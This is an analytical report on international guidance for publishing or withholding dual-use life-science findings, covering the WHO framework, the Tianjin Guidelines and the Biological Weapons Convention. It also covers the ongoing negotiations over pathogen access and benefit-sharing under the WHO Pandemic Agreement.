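# WHO and international guidance on sharing or withholding dual-use life-science findings

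## What can be shared or withheld, and which international texts apply

Scientists normally publish what they learn so that others can check it and build on it. Some life-science findings could help someone cause a pandemic, which raises the question of whether researchers should publish them by default. Withholding them has drawbacks too, because the same facts may help a health agency spot a dangerous virus early or a company design a vaccine. Withholding means any limit on wide dissemination, whether by delaying publication, removing some detail, giving access only to selected readers, or not publishing at all.

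Governments and scientific bodies have written several international texts relevant to sharing or withholding dual-use findings. Some give advice on preventing misuse. Another, the Pandemic Agreement, pushes countries to share pathogens and research results quickly. The Member States of the World Health Organization (WHO, the United Nations' health agency) adopted it in 2025. These texts address different concerns and use words like "sharing" in different senses, so the definitions need care.

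### Dual-use research, hazard and risk

The glossary of WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022; "the WHO framework") gives the main definitions. It defines dual-use research as research conducted for peaceful and beneficial purposes but which could yield knowledge, methods, products or technologies that someone could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. By contrast, WHO treats accidents, such as a laboratory worker catching the virus under study, as a matter of biosafety, which the framework also covers.

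Much ordinary biology fits that definition. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the narrower class of research that someone could easily misapply to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". Reasonable people will disagree about which research qualifies, because the glossary has no test for "easily" or "minor", and what is easy for a state laboratory may be too hard for an amateur. WHO concedes that the field has no universal definitions. Some languages have one word for both biosafety and biosecurity (the protection of biological materials and information against theft and misuse).

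WHO also distinguishes a hazard from a risk. A hazard is an object, situation or piece of information that could cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A published paper can therefore be a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on how likely misuse is and what would follow from it. For example, two papers might describe equally sensitive work, one on a disease against which most people have had an effective vaccine and the other on a disease with no vaccine. The label DURC might fit both papers, but their risks would differ a lot.

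Neither definition includes benefits, so anyone deciding about publication has to consider them separately, which is hard to do well. WHO notes that few of the existing assessment methods balance benefits against risks, and that the long-term uses of basic research are difficult to foresee. It also cites researchers who were looking for a way to control mice as pests and accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, more virulent. A funder reading their proposal might have had little reason to expect that. Partly because of such cases, WHO wants oversight to run from the first idea through funding and laboratory work to publication. If oversight began only when a manuscript reached an editor, several people would already know the result.

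### A finding, a sequence and a sample

Discussions of "sharing" in this field often conflate three things that different people control. A single case of ordinary seasonal flu can provide a harmless example of each.

A physical sample, such as a swab from a patient, has to be packed, shipped and received in a suitable building. The national laboratory that holds it can therefore decide who gets some, within the rules of the state. In the resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement, published by WHO (2025), states reaffirmed their sovereign rights over their biological resources and their right to make national laws on access and benefit-sharing. Benefit-sharing is the principle that those who provide pathogens or sequence data receive a fair part of what others make with them, such as vaccines.

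The laboratory then reads the virus's genetic code and saves it as a computer file, known as pathogen sequence data. The laboratory usually chooses whether and when to upload the file to a database, and the database's operators set the conditions for reading and reusing it. The file is easy to copy, and once it has spread, nobody can withdraw it. Governments are still arguing over how much control they should have at this stage. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a report for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes rival proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union, which differ on where to keep pathogen materials and data and how to include existing sequences.

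Months later, researchers compare patients across the country and report that the season's vaccine protected older people less well than younger ones. A finding is something researchers have learned, like this result, or something they have made, such as a new diagnostic test. The authors decide whether to submit a paper and a journal's editors decide whether to publish it, though authors can also post it online before any editor has seen it. Funders and employers may have a say. Governments usually don't intervene unless a law on secrecy or exports applies.

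A journal that rejects a paper does not remove the related sample or sequence data from where they are stored, and a government that refuses to ship a sample cannot withdraw a sequence that is already public. The categories still overlap. Papers often come with sequence data, and WHO lists the creation of pathogens from synthetic DNA among its safety and security concerns, so nobody can assume that a sequence is safe to release merely because a file cannot infect anyone.

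### The weapons ban and WHO's first guidance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 is the oldest text still central to the subject. This treaty bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but not their possession. The BWC binds the states that have joined it, and they have passed national laws to carry it out. They hold a review conference every five years and send one another reports meant to reduce suspicion, but WHO points out that the BWC has no mechanism for verifying compliance.

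The BWC bans biological weapons but sets no procedure for deciding whether a well-intentioned paper should be published. WHO reports that many life scientists worldwide have no biosecurity training and are unfamiliar with the BWC, and that this lack of awareness is more acute in low- and middle-income countries, where resources are also short.

WHO began to fill that gap in 2010 with *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*, a non-binding guidance document for its Member States. The document covered infectious agents and toxins, and based the management of biological risks on research excellence, ethics, biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. In 2022 WHO widened the subject to all the life sciences and the fields that now overlap with them, including neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

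### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 grew out of diplomacy around the BWC. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a working paper to the treaty's Eighth Review Conference, proposing a model code of conduct for biological scientists. Experts at Tianjin University had drafted it. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) reports that the two countries submitted a further document in 2018, and that in June of that year the Chinese foreign ministry, the university and the BWC's small support unit held a workshop in Tianjin. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the treaty's meetings, suggested there naming the proposal after the city.

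The present text dates from 2021. Tianjin University worked on it from January with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine. They held two online workshops, on 8 April and 26 May, with more than 20 scientists from 16 countries, and IAP endorsed the result on 7 July. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* matches Wang and colleagues' account on the main steps, but neither source is independent, because Wang and colleagues work at Tianjin University and IAP was a partner in the project. Both also record the involvement of the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, an unusual pair of backers for a document on biological security.

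*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (23 August 2021), a working paper by China and Pakistan for a BWC meeting, includes the full text of the guidelines as an annex. Under one of the ten short principles, scientists and journals should balance benefit against harm when they disseminate findings. The drafters defined "scientists" broadly to include people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological work. They encouraged research institutions and governments to adopt elements of the text in their own rules. They focused on intentional misuse but called preventing unintentional harm equally important.

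None of this is legally binding. China and Pakistan asked the BWC's Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines, but they spoke only of voluntary adoption. An endorsement would have given the guidelines more prestige and perhaps more readers, but it would not have required laboratories to change anything.

### How WHO wrote its framework

WHO began work on its framework in 2020, when its Science Division held three dialogues with academies and science councils, publishers and editors, and research donors. A consultative meeting on 11 March 2021 led to three working groups, which covered values and principles, tools for governance, and education and awareness. The groups reported to a second meeting on 7 September, where the participants included staff of the Nature journals and a representative of bioRxiv and medRxiv, two sites where scientists post papers before peer review. WHO then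 set up two more groups, one to write the glossary and combine the working groups' material, and the other to test the framework against invented scenarios. It put a draft online for three weeks of public comment in February 2022, sent it to outside reviewers and published the framework that September.

Work on WHO's guidance and the Tianjin Guidelines overlapped in time and involved some of the same people. Peter McGrath, IAP's coordinator, helped to draft and edit the Tianjin Guidelines and sat on WHO's working group on education. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins center was rapporteur of WHO's working group on tools. Agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it would be if people with no connection to each other had written them.

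WHO wrote the framework mainly for policy-makers and regulators, but also for scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, companies and others. It includes a checklist for publishers and editors. The framework is "not intended to be prescriptive", and WHO expects each country to adapt it to its own needs. WHO promised to evaluate experience with the framework three to five years after publication, between late 2025 and late 2027.

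### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The WHO framework is voluntary guidance, so a government that ignores it breaks no international law. A ministry, university, funder or journal may copy part of the framework into its own rules, which then bind the people under them. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification (formal approval under each country's own constitution), but it normally applies to individual scientists only through national law.

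The Pandemic Agreement is, or will be, a treaty in this sense. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's Member States, adopted it on 20 May 2025, after negotiations that began in the wake of COVID-19. It is addressed to states and regional bodies such as the European Union, and it covers some research findings as well as pathogen samples and sequence data. Under Article 9, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), an archive of diplomatic documents, each party must support, subject to national law and policy, "rapid and transparent publication" of clinical trial protocols and other research results related to carrying out the agreement. In Article 12 the parties establish Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), a system for quickly sharing pathogens and their sequences in return for a fair part of the benefits.

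Its enforcement would be limited. Parties in a dispute would have to seek a peaceful settlement, but they would go to arbitration only if they agreed to it. WHO's staff would gain no authority to direct any country's laws.

The agreement does not yet bind any state. States cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex setting out the details of PABS, including definitions of the pathogens, materials and sequence information it would cover. The agreement then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. The WHO resolution urges states to act in line with the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before then, so for now the agreement has about the same legal weight as the guidance on dual-use research.

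The negotiators missed their deadline to deliver the annex to the Assembly of May 2026, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. A special session could have adopted the annex as early as the end of 2026, though Buder reported in July that people close to the talks thought this unlikely. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that countries were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" should mean at the September round. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) records that, after the November round, the Member States recommitted to finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027.

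## When the guidance allows a finding to be withheld

The WHO framework treats access to scientific information as essential for understanding health problems, finding solutions and making decisions on good evidence. But the same entry in its table of values and principles allows dissemination to be curtailed "on rare occasions", when an assessment concludes that sharing the information widely would threaten safety or security. Authors might have to change the manuscript, or the journal might publish only part of it. Either way, the published paper should state that something is missing, so that readers don't get a false picture of the work.

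WHO does not define "rare" or specify who decides whether to withhold a finding. Because WHO says only that such a decision "may" follow, an editor could publish despite a worrying assessment and still comply with the guidance.

WHO repeats the exception more firmly in its advice to publishers and editors. They are normally obliged to make scientific information available, but not when a risk assessment concludes that publication poses a safety or security threat. Taken literally, this means that a threat justifies withholding, whatever the benefits. In its checklist for publishers, however, WHO asks whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. The two tests can lead to different decisions about a paper that poses a real threat but would also greatly help vaccine makers. The checklist's test is more sensible, since almost any important paper on a dangerous pathogen poses some threat.

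The checklist gives full publication, delayed publication and publication alongside opinion papers as examples of options for journals. The advice to publishers adds heavy modification and partial publication. WHO also asks journals whether they protect the careers of researchers who choose not to publish because of possible misuse, so it clearly considers complete non-publication an option too. The reference to limiting "wide" dissemination suggests that a few selected readers might still see the whole paper. But none of these passages explains how a journal would choose those readers or keep the material confidential, which was a practical problem in the 2011–2012 dispute over H5N1 bird flu research.

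### The conflict with reproducibility

Under the framework's principle of integrity, scientists should communicate their work "in sufficient detail to permit its reproduction" and careful peer review. Yet WHO also wants reviewers to look out for information that would let others "inappropriately repeat risky experiments". Often the same details would allow both uses. Removing them prevents other laboratories from checking the result, and a mistake could go uncorrected for years.

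A journal can reduce the conflict by giving peer reviewers the complete manuscript and shortening only the published version. WHO sees peer review partly as a way to catch safety and security problems, which reviewers can't do if the worrying part has already been removed. This approach doesn't help laboratories that later want to repeat the work. A note disclosing the omission keeps the paper from misleading readers, but it doesn't help those laboratories either, and it might show a hostile reader where to look.

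WHO acknowledges in the checklist that security and openness can conflict, and that there is "no single approach" to resolving this. It recommends that people decide according to local circumstances, through open and accountable processes. That is reasonable general advice, but openness is difficult when fully explaining a decision would reveal the sensitive detail.

### The Tianjin principle

The Tianjin Guidelines are much briefer on publication. China's ambassador to the United Nations circulated the full text in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021). Under the seventh principle, scientists and journals should "strike a balance when disseminating research findings between maximizing benefits and minimizing harm". They should publicise the benefits of research widely while limiting the risks of publication, and scientists should be aware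 of how someone might deliberately misuse their results. The two-sentence principle does not mention delaying a paper, cutting it or telling readers about a cut. The ninth principle adds that research institutions, funders and regulators should have ways to monitor and reduce risks in "scientific activities and dissemination". It does not specify any steps either.

The WHO framework and the Tianjin principle both weigh benefits against harms, and neither gives governments a veto. They differ mainly in doubtful cases, where the WHO framework favours publication because it treats withholding as an exception that an assessment has to justify. The Tianjin principle has no such presumption, so an editor following it could publish or withhold the same paper. WHO's exception also covers threats to safety, such as an accident in a laboratory that repeats the work, while the Tianjin principle concentrates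 on deliberate misuse.

A journal could follow both WHO's guidance and the Tianjin Guidelines by using WHO's more detailed advice to strike the balance that the Tianjin principle requires. WHO seems to see no conflict between the two, since its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) gives the Tianjin Guidelines as an example of a code of ethics that can help set norms.

### The case for withholding one finding

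Neither text contains a full argument for withholding a particular paper, so the one below is reconstructed from the two sets of principles and the questions in WHO's checklists.

1. Someone could foreseeably misuse the finding to cause harm.
2. Publication would add materially to that danger.
3. The benefits of publication do not outweigh the added danger.
4. No milder step would reduce the danger enough.
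5. Someone competent is in a position to decide.

All five have to hold. If openness is the default, serious doubt about any one of them is a reason to publish.

The first premise is too easy to satisfy. With a little imagination, someone can foresee a misuse for most work on pathogens, and a test that nearly every paper meets doesn't help an editor choose. WHO's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" rules out far-fetched consequences, but reviewers will disagree about what is reasonable. Lists of dangerous agents would be more precise, but WHO warns that they go out of date quickly. They can also omit relevant agents. Two American oversight policies, from 2012 and 2017, would not have covered a controversial 2002 paper on the synthesis of poliovirus, because poliovirus was on neither list.

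The second premise concerns how much a paper adds to what a hostile reader could already find, which may be little. The lead researcher on the poliovirus paper argued that it added no risk because others had already published that such a synthesis was possible in theory. This argument has some force, but a working demonstration can still help someone by removing doubt about whether an attempt would succeed. Withholding also achieves little if the authors can publish elsewhere. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, a report on its meeting with publishers and editors in September 2025, identifies alternative publication routes as a weak point.

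The main objection to the third premise is that benefits and dangers have no common unit. WHO asks who benefits, over what time and by what measure, and accepts that value judgements will shape the answers. IAP and the US National Academies tried out two qualitative assessment methods and found them useful for systematic discussion of security risks, but said that frameworks for assessing benefits were also needed. A panel might therefore have a careful account of the dangers and only a vague one of the benefits, which would bias it towards withholding. Scientists could bias it towards sharing because, as WHO notes, they have an incentive to stress the benefits of their own work.

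The fourth premise applies at each level of restriction. Anyone who wants to block a paper entirely has to explain why cutting a section would not be enough, and anyone who wants to cut a section has to explain why a short delay or an accompanying commentary would not be enough. WHO similarly says that measures should be commensurate with the risk. Milder steps can fail, so the premise can support a complete ban despite the objection that a milder step is nearly always available. An expert may be able to work out a missing section from the rest of the paper, and a delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to prepare a defence.

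On the fifth premise, every candidate for judging whether to withhold a finding has a drawback. Researchers know their own work best, but publication matters a great deal to their careers. Some journals lack the in-house expertise for a thorough review, according to WHO. A government body may know more about real threats, but it may also keep too much secret or meet too rarely. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, met in 2017 and then not until January 2020, and it had not met again by the time WHO wrote its account.

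Because publication cannot be undone, a journal has good reason to delay a paper for a few weeks when its risks are unclear, so that experts can read it. This is a weaker reason to withhold a paper permanently, because other scientists may reach the same result, and in the meantime people go without knowledge that could have protected them.

### The 1918 influenza virus

WHO describes a real decision in an annex to the framework, and it is a useful test of the guidance. In 2005, scientists from three US government bodies and a New York medical school published a paper in *Science* on their reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They argued that another influenza pandemic was likely, that knowledge of the old virus could help scientists understand new ones, and that the work might lead to treatments. Critics feared that terrorists could use the paper as a blueprint. They also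 thought the benefits were poorly defined, and said that scientists could have prepared for a pandemic by studying other influenza viruses.

*Science* consulted outside experts and asked the authors to discuss the results with federal officials before publication. The NSABB reviewed the paper and voted unanimously in favour of publishing it. It judged that the potential benefits to scientific understanding outweighed the risk of misuse, and it wanted to encourage more research on pandemic preparedness.

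The board accepted that misuse was possible but decided that the benefits were greater, so the case for withholding failed on the third premise. After that decision, the board had no need to consider a delay or a shortened version, and WHO does not report whether it did. The second premise was open to argument. Some of the sensitive information was already public, so the paper may have added little, but critics thought that the paper and the public information were more dangerous together.

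The criticism about other influenza viruses is an objection to doing the research. By the time the board read the paper, the virus already existed and it was too late to do a safer study instead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the laboratory work took place, had required approval from a biosafety committee and an animal-care committee before the work began. In WHO's account, those committees dealt with containing the virus safely. The debate about misuse that WHO describes was about the finished paper, and US regulators added the virus to their list of specially controlled agents only after the research.

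The board members who voted unanimously were competent, but they advised a government whose own agencies had funded the work and done much of it. This doesn't make them wrong, though a reader in another country might have wanted a second opinion. WHO thinks that later progress in pandemic preparedness partly answers the critics, but concedes that scientists might have made the key discovery with a different virus. The board could not have known about that progress in 2005, so the progress can't have justified its decision. WHO also says that the level of benefit needed to outweigh the risk "will change between stakeholders", so another competent board could have voted no on the same paper.

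The process was at least better than in 2002. The lead researcher on the poliovirus paper later said that the editors of *Science* had demanded that his team remove a discussion of ethics and security risks, and that the journal had raised no security concerns. In 2003, editors of several life-science journals issued a joint statement on reviewing manuscripts for such risks, and the US government created the NSABB in 2004.

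### No threshold, no named judge and a late start

Neither text sets a threshold at which danger justifies withholding a finding or names a body that should decide. WHO gives its most specific advice on withholding to journals, which are the last to see the work.

WHO answers the first two complaints by saying that countries differ in their resources, laws, types of research and tolerance of risk, so a single approach would be neither possible nor appropriate. This is convincing on the question of who decides. France has had a national advisory council on biosecurity since 2015, and the Netherlands has a Biosecurity Office inside its public health institute. British law requires every organisation that does genetic modification to have an internal committee, which can refuse permission for an experiment. A small country with two relevant laboratories would not need to copy any of these.

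The same reply is less convincing for the threshold. People everywhere can read a published paper, so a country with a high tolerance for risk in effect decides for its neighbours. WHO raises this problem in a scenario about two countries with unequal rules. It could have set a minimum, such as a short list of circumstances in which a journal should always seek outside advice, and let countries add to it.

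The complaint about timing is partly unfair, because the guidance also calls for review before and during research. WHO calls scientists the first line of control and research institutions the second. It wants a multidisciplinary review to assess whether a less risky study would be equally beneficial, and whether the researchers should change their publication plans, during the project or afterwards. Funders can make this review a condition of a grant. The European Commission asks applicants whose projects carry a risk of misuse to consider appointing an independent ethics adviser or a security officer. Canada requires every organisation to assess the dual-use risks of its research, whoever funds it.

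But WHO found that few countries had laws specifically on dual-use research, and that those with oversight often applied it only to publicly funded work. In much of the world, a journal editor may therefore still be the first person to ask about misuse. In its checklist for publishers, WHO points out that the only way to reduce the risk to zero is not to do the research, but publishers see the research after it is done. Early review could spare editors many of these decisions, but not all, because some experiments produce dangerous results that nobody expected.

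### What has become of the guidance

In its February 2026 questions and answers, WHO acknowledged that no international standard exists for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. It wrote that many journals assess manuscripts voluntarily, but not consistently. It referred publishers back to the framework's checklist, whose central question is whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but this gives editors little help in working out the answer.

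The publishers and editors who met WHO in September 2025 had faced similar difficulties. They described existing practices such as author declarations, expert review and escalation of difficult papers for further scrutiny. According to WHO, participants concluded that assessment methods needed to be more alike and that journals needed more expertise in new fields.

Uganda has piloted the framework, and WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* describes the resulting national report as a key resource. The InterAcademy Partnership has publicised a WHO online course based on the framework, which takes about three hours and is open to researchers, funders, publishers and officials. In early 2026, WHO was also preparing a tool to help countries manage biological risks and evaluate how they do so. This is evidence that WHO is promoting the framework and that at least one government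 has taken it seriously, but a journal or ministry handling a paper differently because of the framework would be stronger evidence of uptake.

The Tianjin Guidelines have been less successful in the BWC. In April 2022 China and Pakistan (2022) and their co-sponsors declared that they "fully subscribe" to the guidelines, and they hoped that year's review conference would endorse them. The conference seems to have ended in December without doing so. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) recounts that the conference president dropped the customary declaration and article-by-article review from the final document because states could not agree on the contents. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the foreign ministry's view that the guidelines had received wide support, which may be true but falls short of consensus.

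The conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and the proposal returned there in a milder form. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have states "welcome" the Tianjin Guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". The group can adopt its report only by consensus. It was still at work in August 2026, when it met for another week, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

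It is unclear whether WHO has begun its promised evaluation of the framework. WHO's web page *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* describes a panel of 20 experts who advise it on the subject, and lists reports of their meetings. As of May 2026, WHO had not announced a review of the framework on that page or on its page about the wider project. It may have started without announcing it, and has until September 2027. The panel can recommend changes to the publication clauses, but WHO decides whether to revise them.

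## Pathogen sharing in return for benefits

The guidance on dual-use research covers findings that may be too dangerous to publish. But governments sometimes refuse to share a virus because they expect other countries to make vaccines from it that their own people won't get. Indonesia raised this complaint in a dispute over H5N1 bird flu that began in 2006, and many lower-income countries make a similar argument in today's negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

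### Indonesia's refusal and the PIP Framework

For decades, countries had sent influenza viruses free of charge to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which studied them and passed suitable ones to vaccine manufacturers. Indonesia, which by then had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples late in 2006. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without permission, and that Indonesians would struggle to afford such a vaccine or to get it in a pandemic.

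The refusal was risky, not least for Indonesians, because without recent samples laboratories abroad could not tell how the virus was changing or whether planned vaccines still matched it. But it worked as a bargaining move. WHO's Member States began negotiating in 2007, and in May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, in which states committed to sharing both influenza viruses with pandemic potential and the resulting benefits "on an equal footing".

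The PIP Framework works through contracts. Laboratories in the network exchange viruses on one set of standard terms. A vaccine manufacturer outside the network signs a different contract with WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is made, reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also make yearly payments that together equal half of its running costs. No influenza pandemic has happened since 2011, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver on time while their home governments were demanding the same vaccines.

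WHO had no equivalent for coronaviruses when COVID-19 began. A Chinese scientist put the virus's sequence online in January 2020, and vaccine developers could use it without promising anything in return. Fletcher (2023), in *Pathogen Sharing*, counts 66 days from then until the first vaccines went into production. Richer countries bought most of the early supply. At the July 2026 negotiating round, the Caribbean Community recalled that its small island members had been at the back of the queue because they had little purchasing power, and said that voluntary measures would not help them (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*).

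Lower-income countries lacked money and factories, and a contract attached to the pathogen's genetic sequence would not have supplied either, so free sharing did not necessarily cause their vaccine shortage. The case for linking sharing to benefits is mainly about bargaining power. In a pandemic these countries can't outbid richer ones for vaccines, but they may have samples and data that vaccine makers need.

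### What Article 12 requires

In Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, WHO's members extended this bargain beyond influenza to other pathogens with pandemic potential. The bargain covers samples and sequence data but not research findings, whose publication does not depend on receiving benefits.

Countries that join would supply the materials and data, but Article 12 sets no deadline and does not specify which laboratory must send what to whom. The negotiators left these details to the annex. They agreed that all parts of PABS must start at the same time, so countries would not have to share pathogens for years while the terms on vaccines were still under discussion. They also asked for both traceability and open access to data, which are hard to combine.

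Many countries have laws on access to biological resources, often based on the Nagoya Protocol of 2010. Under the protocol, users may need a country's consent and must agree with that country on how to share benefits. Under Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, each party would review its laws and, once PABS is running, would not apply rules that contradict or duplicate it. A manufacturer could then face one set of terms instead of dozens.

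Manufacturers' obligations depend on the type of emergency. A public health emergency of international concern is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. It is also a pandemic emergency if the disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a share of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, with a target of 20 per cent of real-time production. It must donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the company's nature and capacity.

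Suppose a company makes 50 million vaccine doses a month. WHO's target share is 10 million, of which the company donates at least 5 million and offers WHO the rest at an affordable price. If the flexibility clause reduced the total share to 14 per cent of production, WHO would get 7 million doses. The minimum donation is a tenth of production whatever the total share, so the company would still donate 5 million and offer the other 2 million for sale.

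The words "real time" matter as much as the percentages because they mean WHO gets doses from the first month. Over a year, this company would make 600 million doses, and WHO's share would be 120 million. If the company owed only a fifth of its yearly output, it could fill richer customers' orders first and deliver all 120 million in the last three months.

The share could still shrink in several ways. It applies only to manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO. If those companies made half of the world's supply, the full 20 per cent of their output would be a tenth of the total. Article 12 also does not define "affordable", and someone would have to pay for the doses that are not free.

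WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. The country that supplied the virus would have no reserved share, so most of the vaccine might go elsewhere. This is sensible for public health, but it makes the exchange collective. A country shares its pathogens partly in the hope that others will do the same when it is in need.

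The other promises are looser. For an international emergency short of a pandemic, the annex must contain benefit-sharing provisions, including "options" for access to products. It must also include options for training, joint research, licences to manufacturers in developing countries and other technology transfer. The value of these provisions depends on the terms that negotiators have yet to write.

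### The federated and hybrid models

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about who keeps the pathogens and data, and when a user must promise something in return. Buder's July report, an issue of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Geneva Telegram*, compares the two main proposals. Both would have a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, databases that meet common standards, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to its sequence data.

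Under the Africa Group's federated model, countries would keep control of the sequence data they generate, ideally in national databases. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, quotes the proposal's principle: "Custody is never surrendered." Users would register once with a central hub at WHO and accept the terms, including those on benefits. They could then analyse the data where it is stored, but could not download the raw sequences unless the country allowed it. Physical samples would still go to reference laboratories, and any recipient would first have to accept a standard contract.

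The European Union's hybrid model leaves more of the existing arrangements in place. Its slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), give the provider of a sample three options, coloured like traffic lights:

- Green: the recipient signs a shipping agreement but makes no promise about benefits.
- Orange: the recipient also commits itself to signing a benefit-sharing contract later.
- Red: the recipient gets nothing until it has signed that contract.

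Similar options would apply to sequence data. WHO could recognise databases with or without user registration, and whether to require registration is a separate dispute. Countries could also continue to share pathogens outside PABS on terms they negotiate themselves.

The hybrid model formally gives each country a free choice, but one country's choice could undercut another's. If the same virus is in two countries and one picks red while the other picks green, a manufacturer can get the sample from the second and owe nothing for it. Countries that need research partners or quick help might feel pressured to choose green. The orange option is also weak, because the slides contain no deadline for signing the contract and no penalty for failing to sign. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, who point this out, write for the Third World Network, which favours the developing countries' position, but their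 description of the slides is accurate.

The federated model would make such evasion harder, but it would also hinder researchers. Scientists often learn how an outbreak is spreading by using their own software to compare large numbers of sequences from many countries. If each country could forbid downloads, scientists would depend on the hub's tools and on every national database working well in an emergency. The Africa Group replies that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That project handles human genomes, which there is a strong privacy reason to keep in their home countries, and the speed of queries on a finished system is weak evidence of how long it would take to build one in countries that lack laboratories and servers. The Africa Group accepts that these countries would need money and technical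 support.

### Contracts now or minimum terms first

In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts. The Group for Equity's 33 members include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, so some of the states asking for firm obligations have large pharmaceutical industries. The submitting states want users' duties settled before anyone gets access. Alternatively, the annex would contain only binding minimum requirements, and WHO would use these to negotiate a contract with each manufacturer.

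Complete contracts would spare WHO from bargaining during an outbreak, when a company with a promising vaccine would have most of the power. Minimum terms would make it easier to set different conditions for a university laboratory, a small maker of tests and a large vaccine company. The PIP Framework falls between the two, with a standard contract that lets manufacturers choose from a list of commitments. The annex could do the same, with separate lists for different users.

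In May 2026 the World Health Assembly told the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". According to Buder, this leaves less room for a system built on voluntary promises, but the content and legal form of the contracts are still disputed.

Countries also disagree about the yearly contributions that Article 12 requires, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* (2026). Some think these payments should only cover the cost of running PABS, while others want them to rise with the commercial value of products that companies develop from shared materials.

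### Which pathogens count

The draft definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan reports that in September 2026 negotiators moved towards combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for judging new ones. They still disagreed about whether the definition should be "comprised of" these two categories or "including" them. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", which would limit their duties to pathogens that are on the list or meet the criteria. Most developed countries prefer "including", which would allow the definition to cover other pathogens too.

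Because the definition is broad, a country might have to share many pathogens that never cause a pandemic, while the 20 per cent target applies only in a pandemic emergency. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies but would not commit to supplying products during them. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that countries would not accept a duty to share on those terms. This objection seems fair, since a country that has to share samples from a smaller emergency should get some of the resulting tests and treatments. Health Policy Watch reports that the European Union has moved a little, accepting some form of structured product sharing in international emergencies short of a pandemic.

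Countries also disagree about how soon a government should notify WHO after identifying such a pathogen. Many, especially developed ones, want a 24-hour limit. The European Union worries that a government might otherwise stay silent on the grounds that there was no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk before notifying anyone, arguing that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote places where they pose no immediate danger to people.

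### Would conditions slow the response?

Lower-income countries argue that governments would share pathogens faster and with less hesitation if they received a fair return. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports several such statements from the opening of the November round. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." Algeria, for the Africa Group and three other countries, warned that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, now speaking for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted its pandemic response to depend on charity.

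By contrast, according to Buder, the European Union and other industrialised countries object to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest research, whoever the user is and whether or not a product follows. They think this could slow research, burden small companies and drive scientists and manufacturers to get their pathogens elsewhere. The *PABS Hybrid Model* slides add that negotiators should compare the proposal with today's fragmented arrangements rather than with an "idealized system" that too few companies might join.

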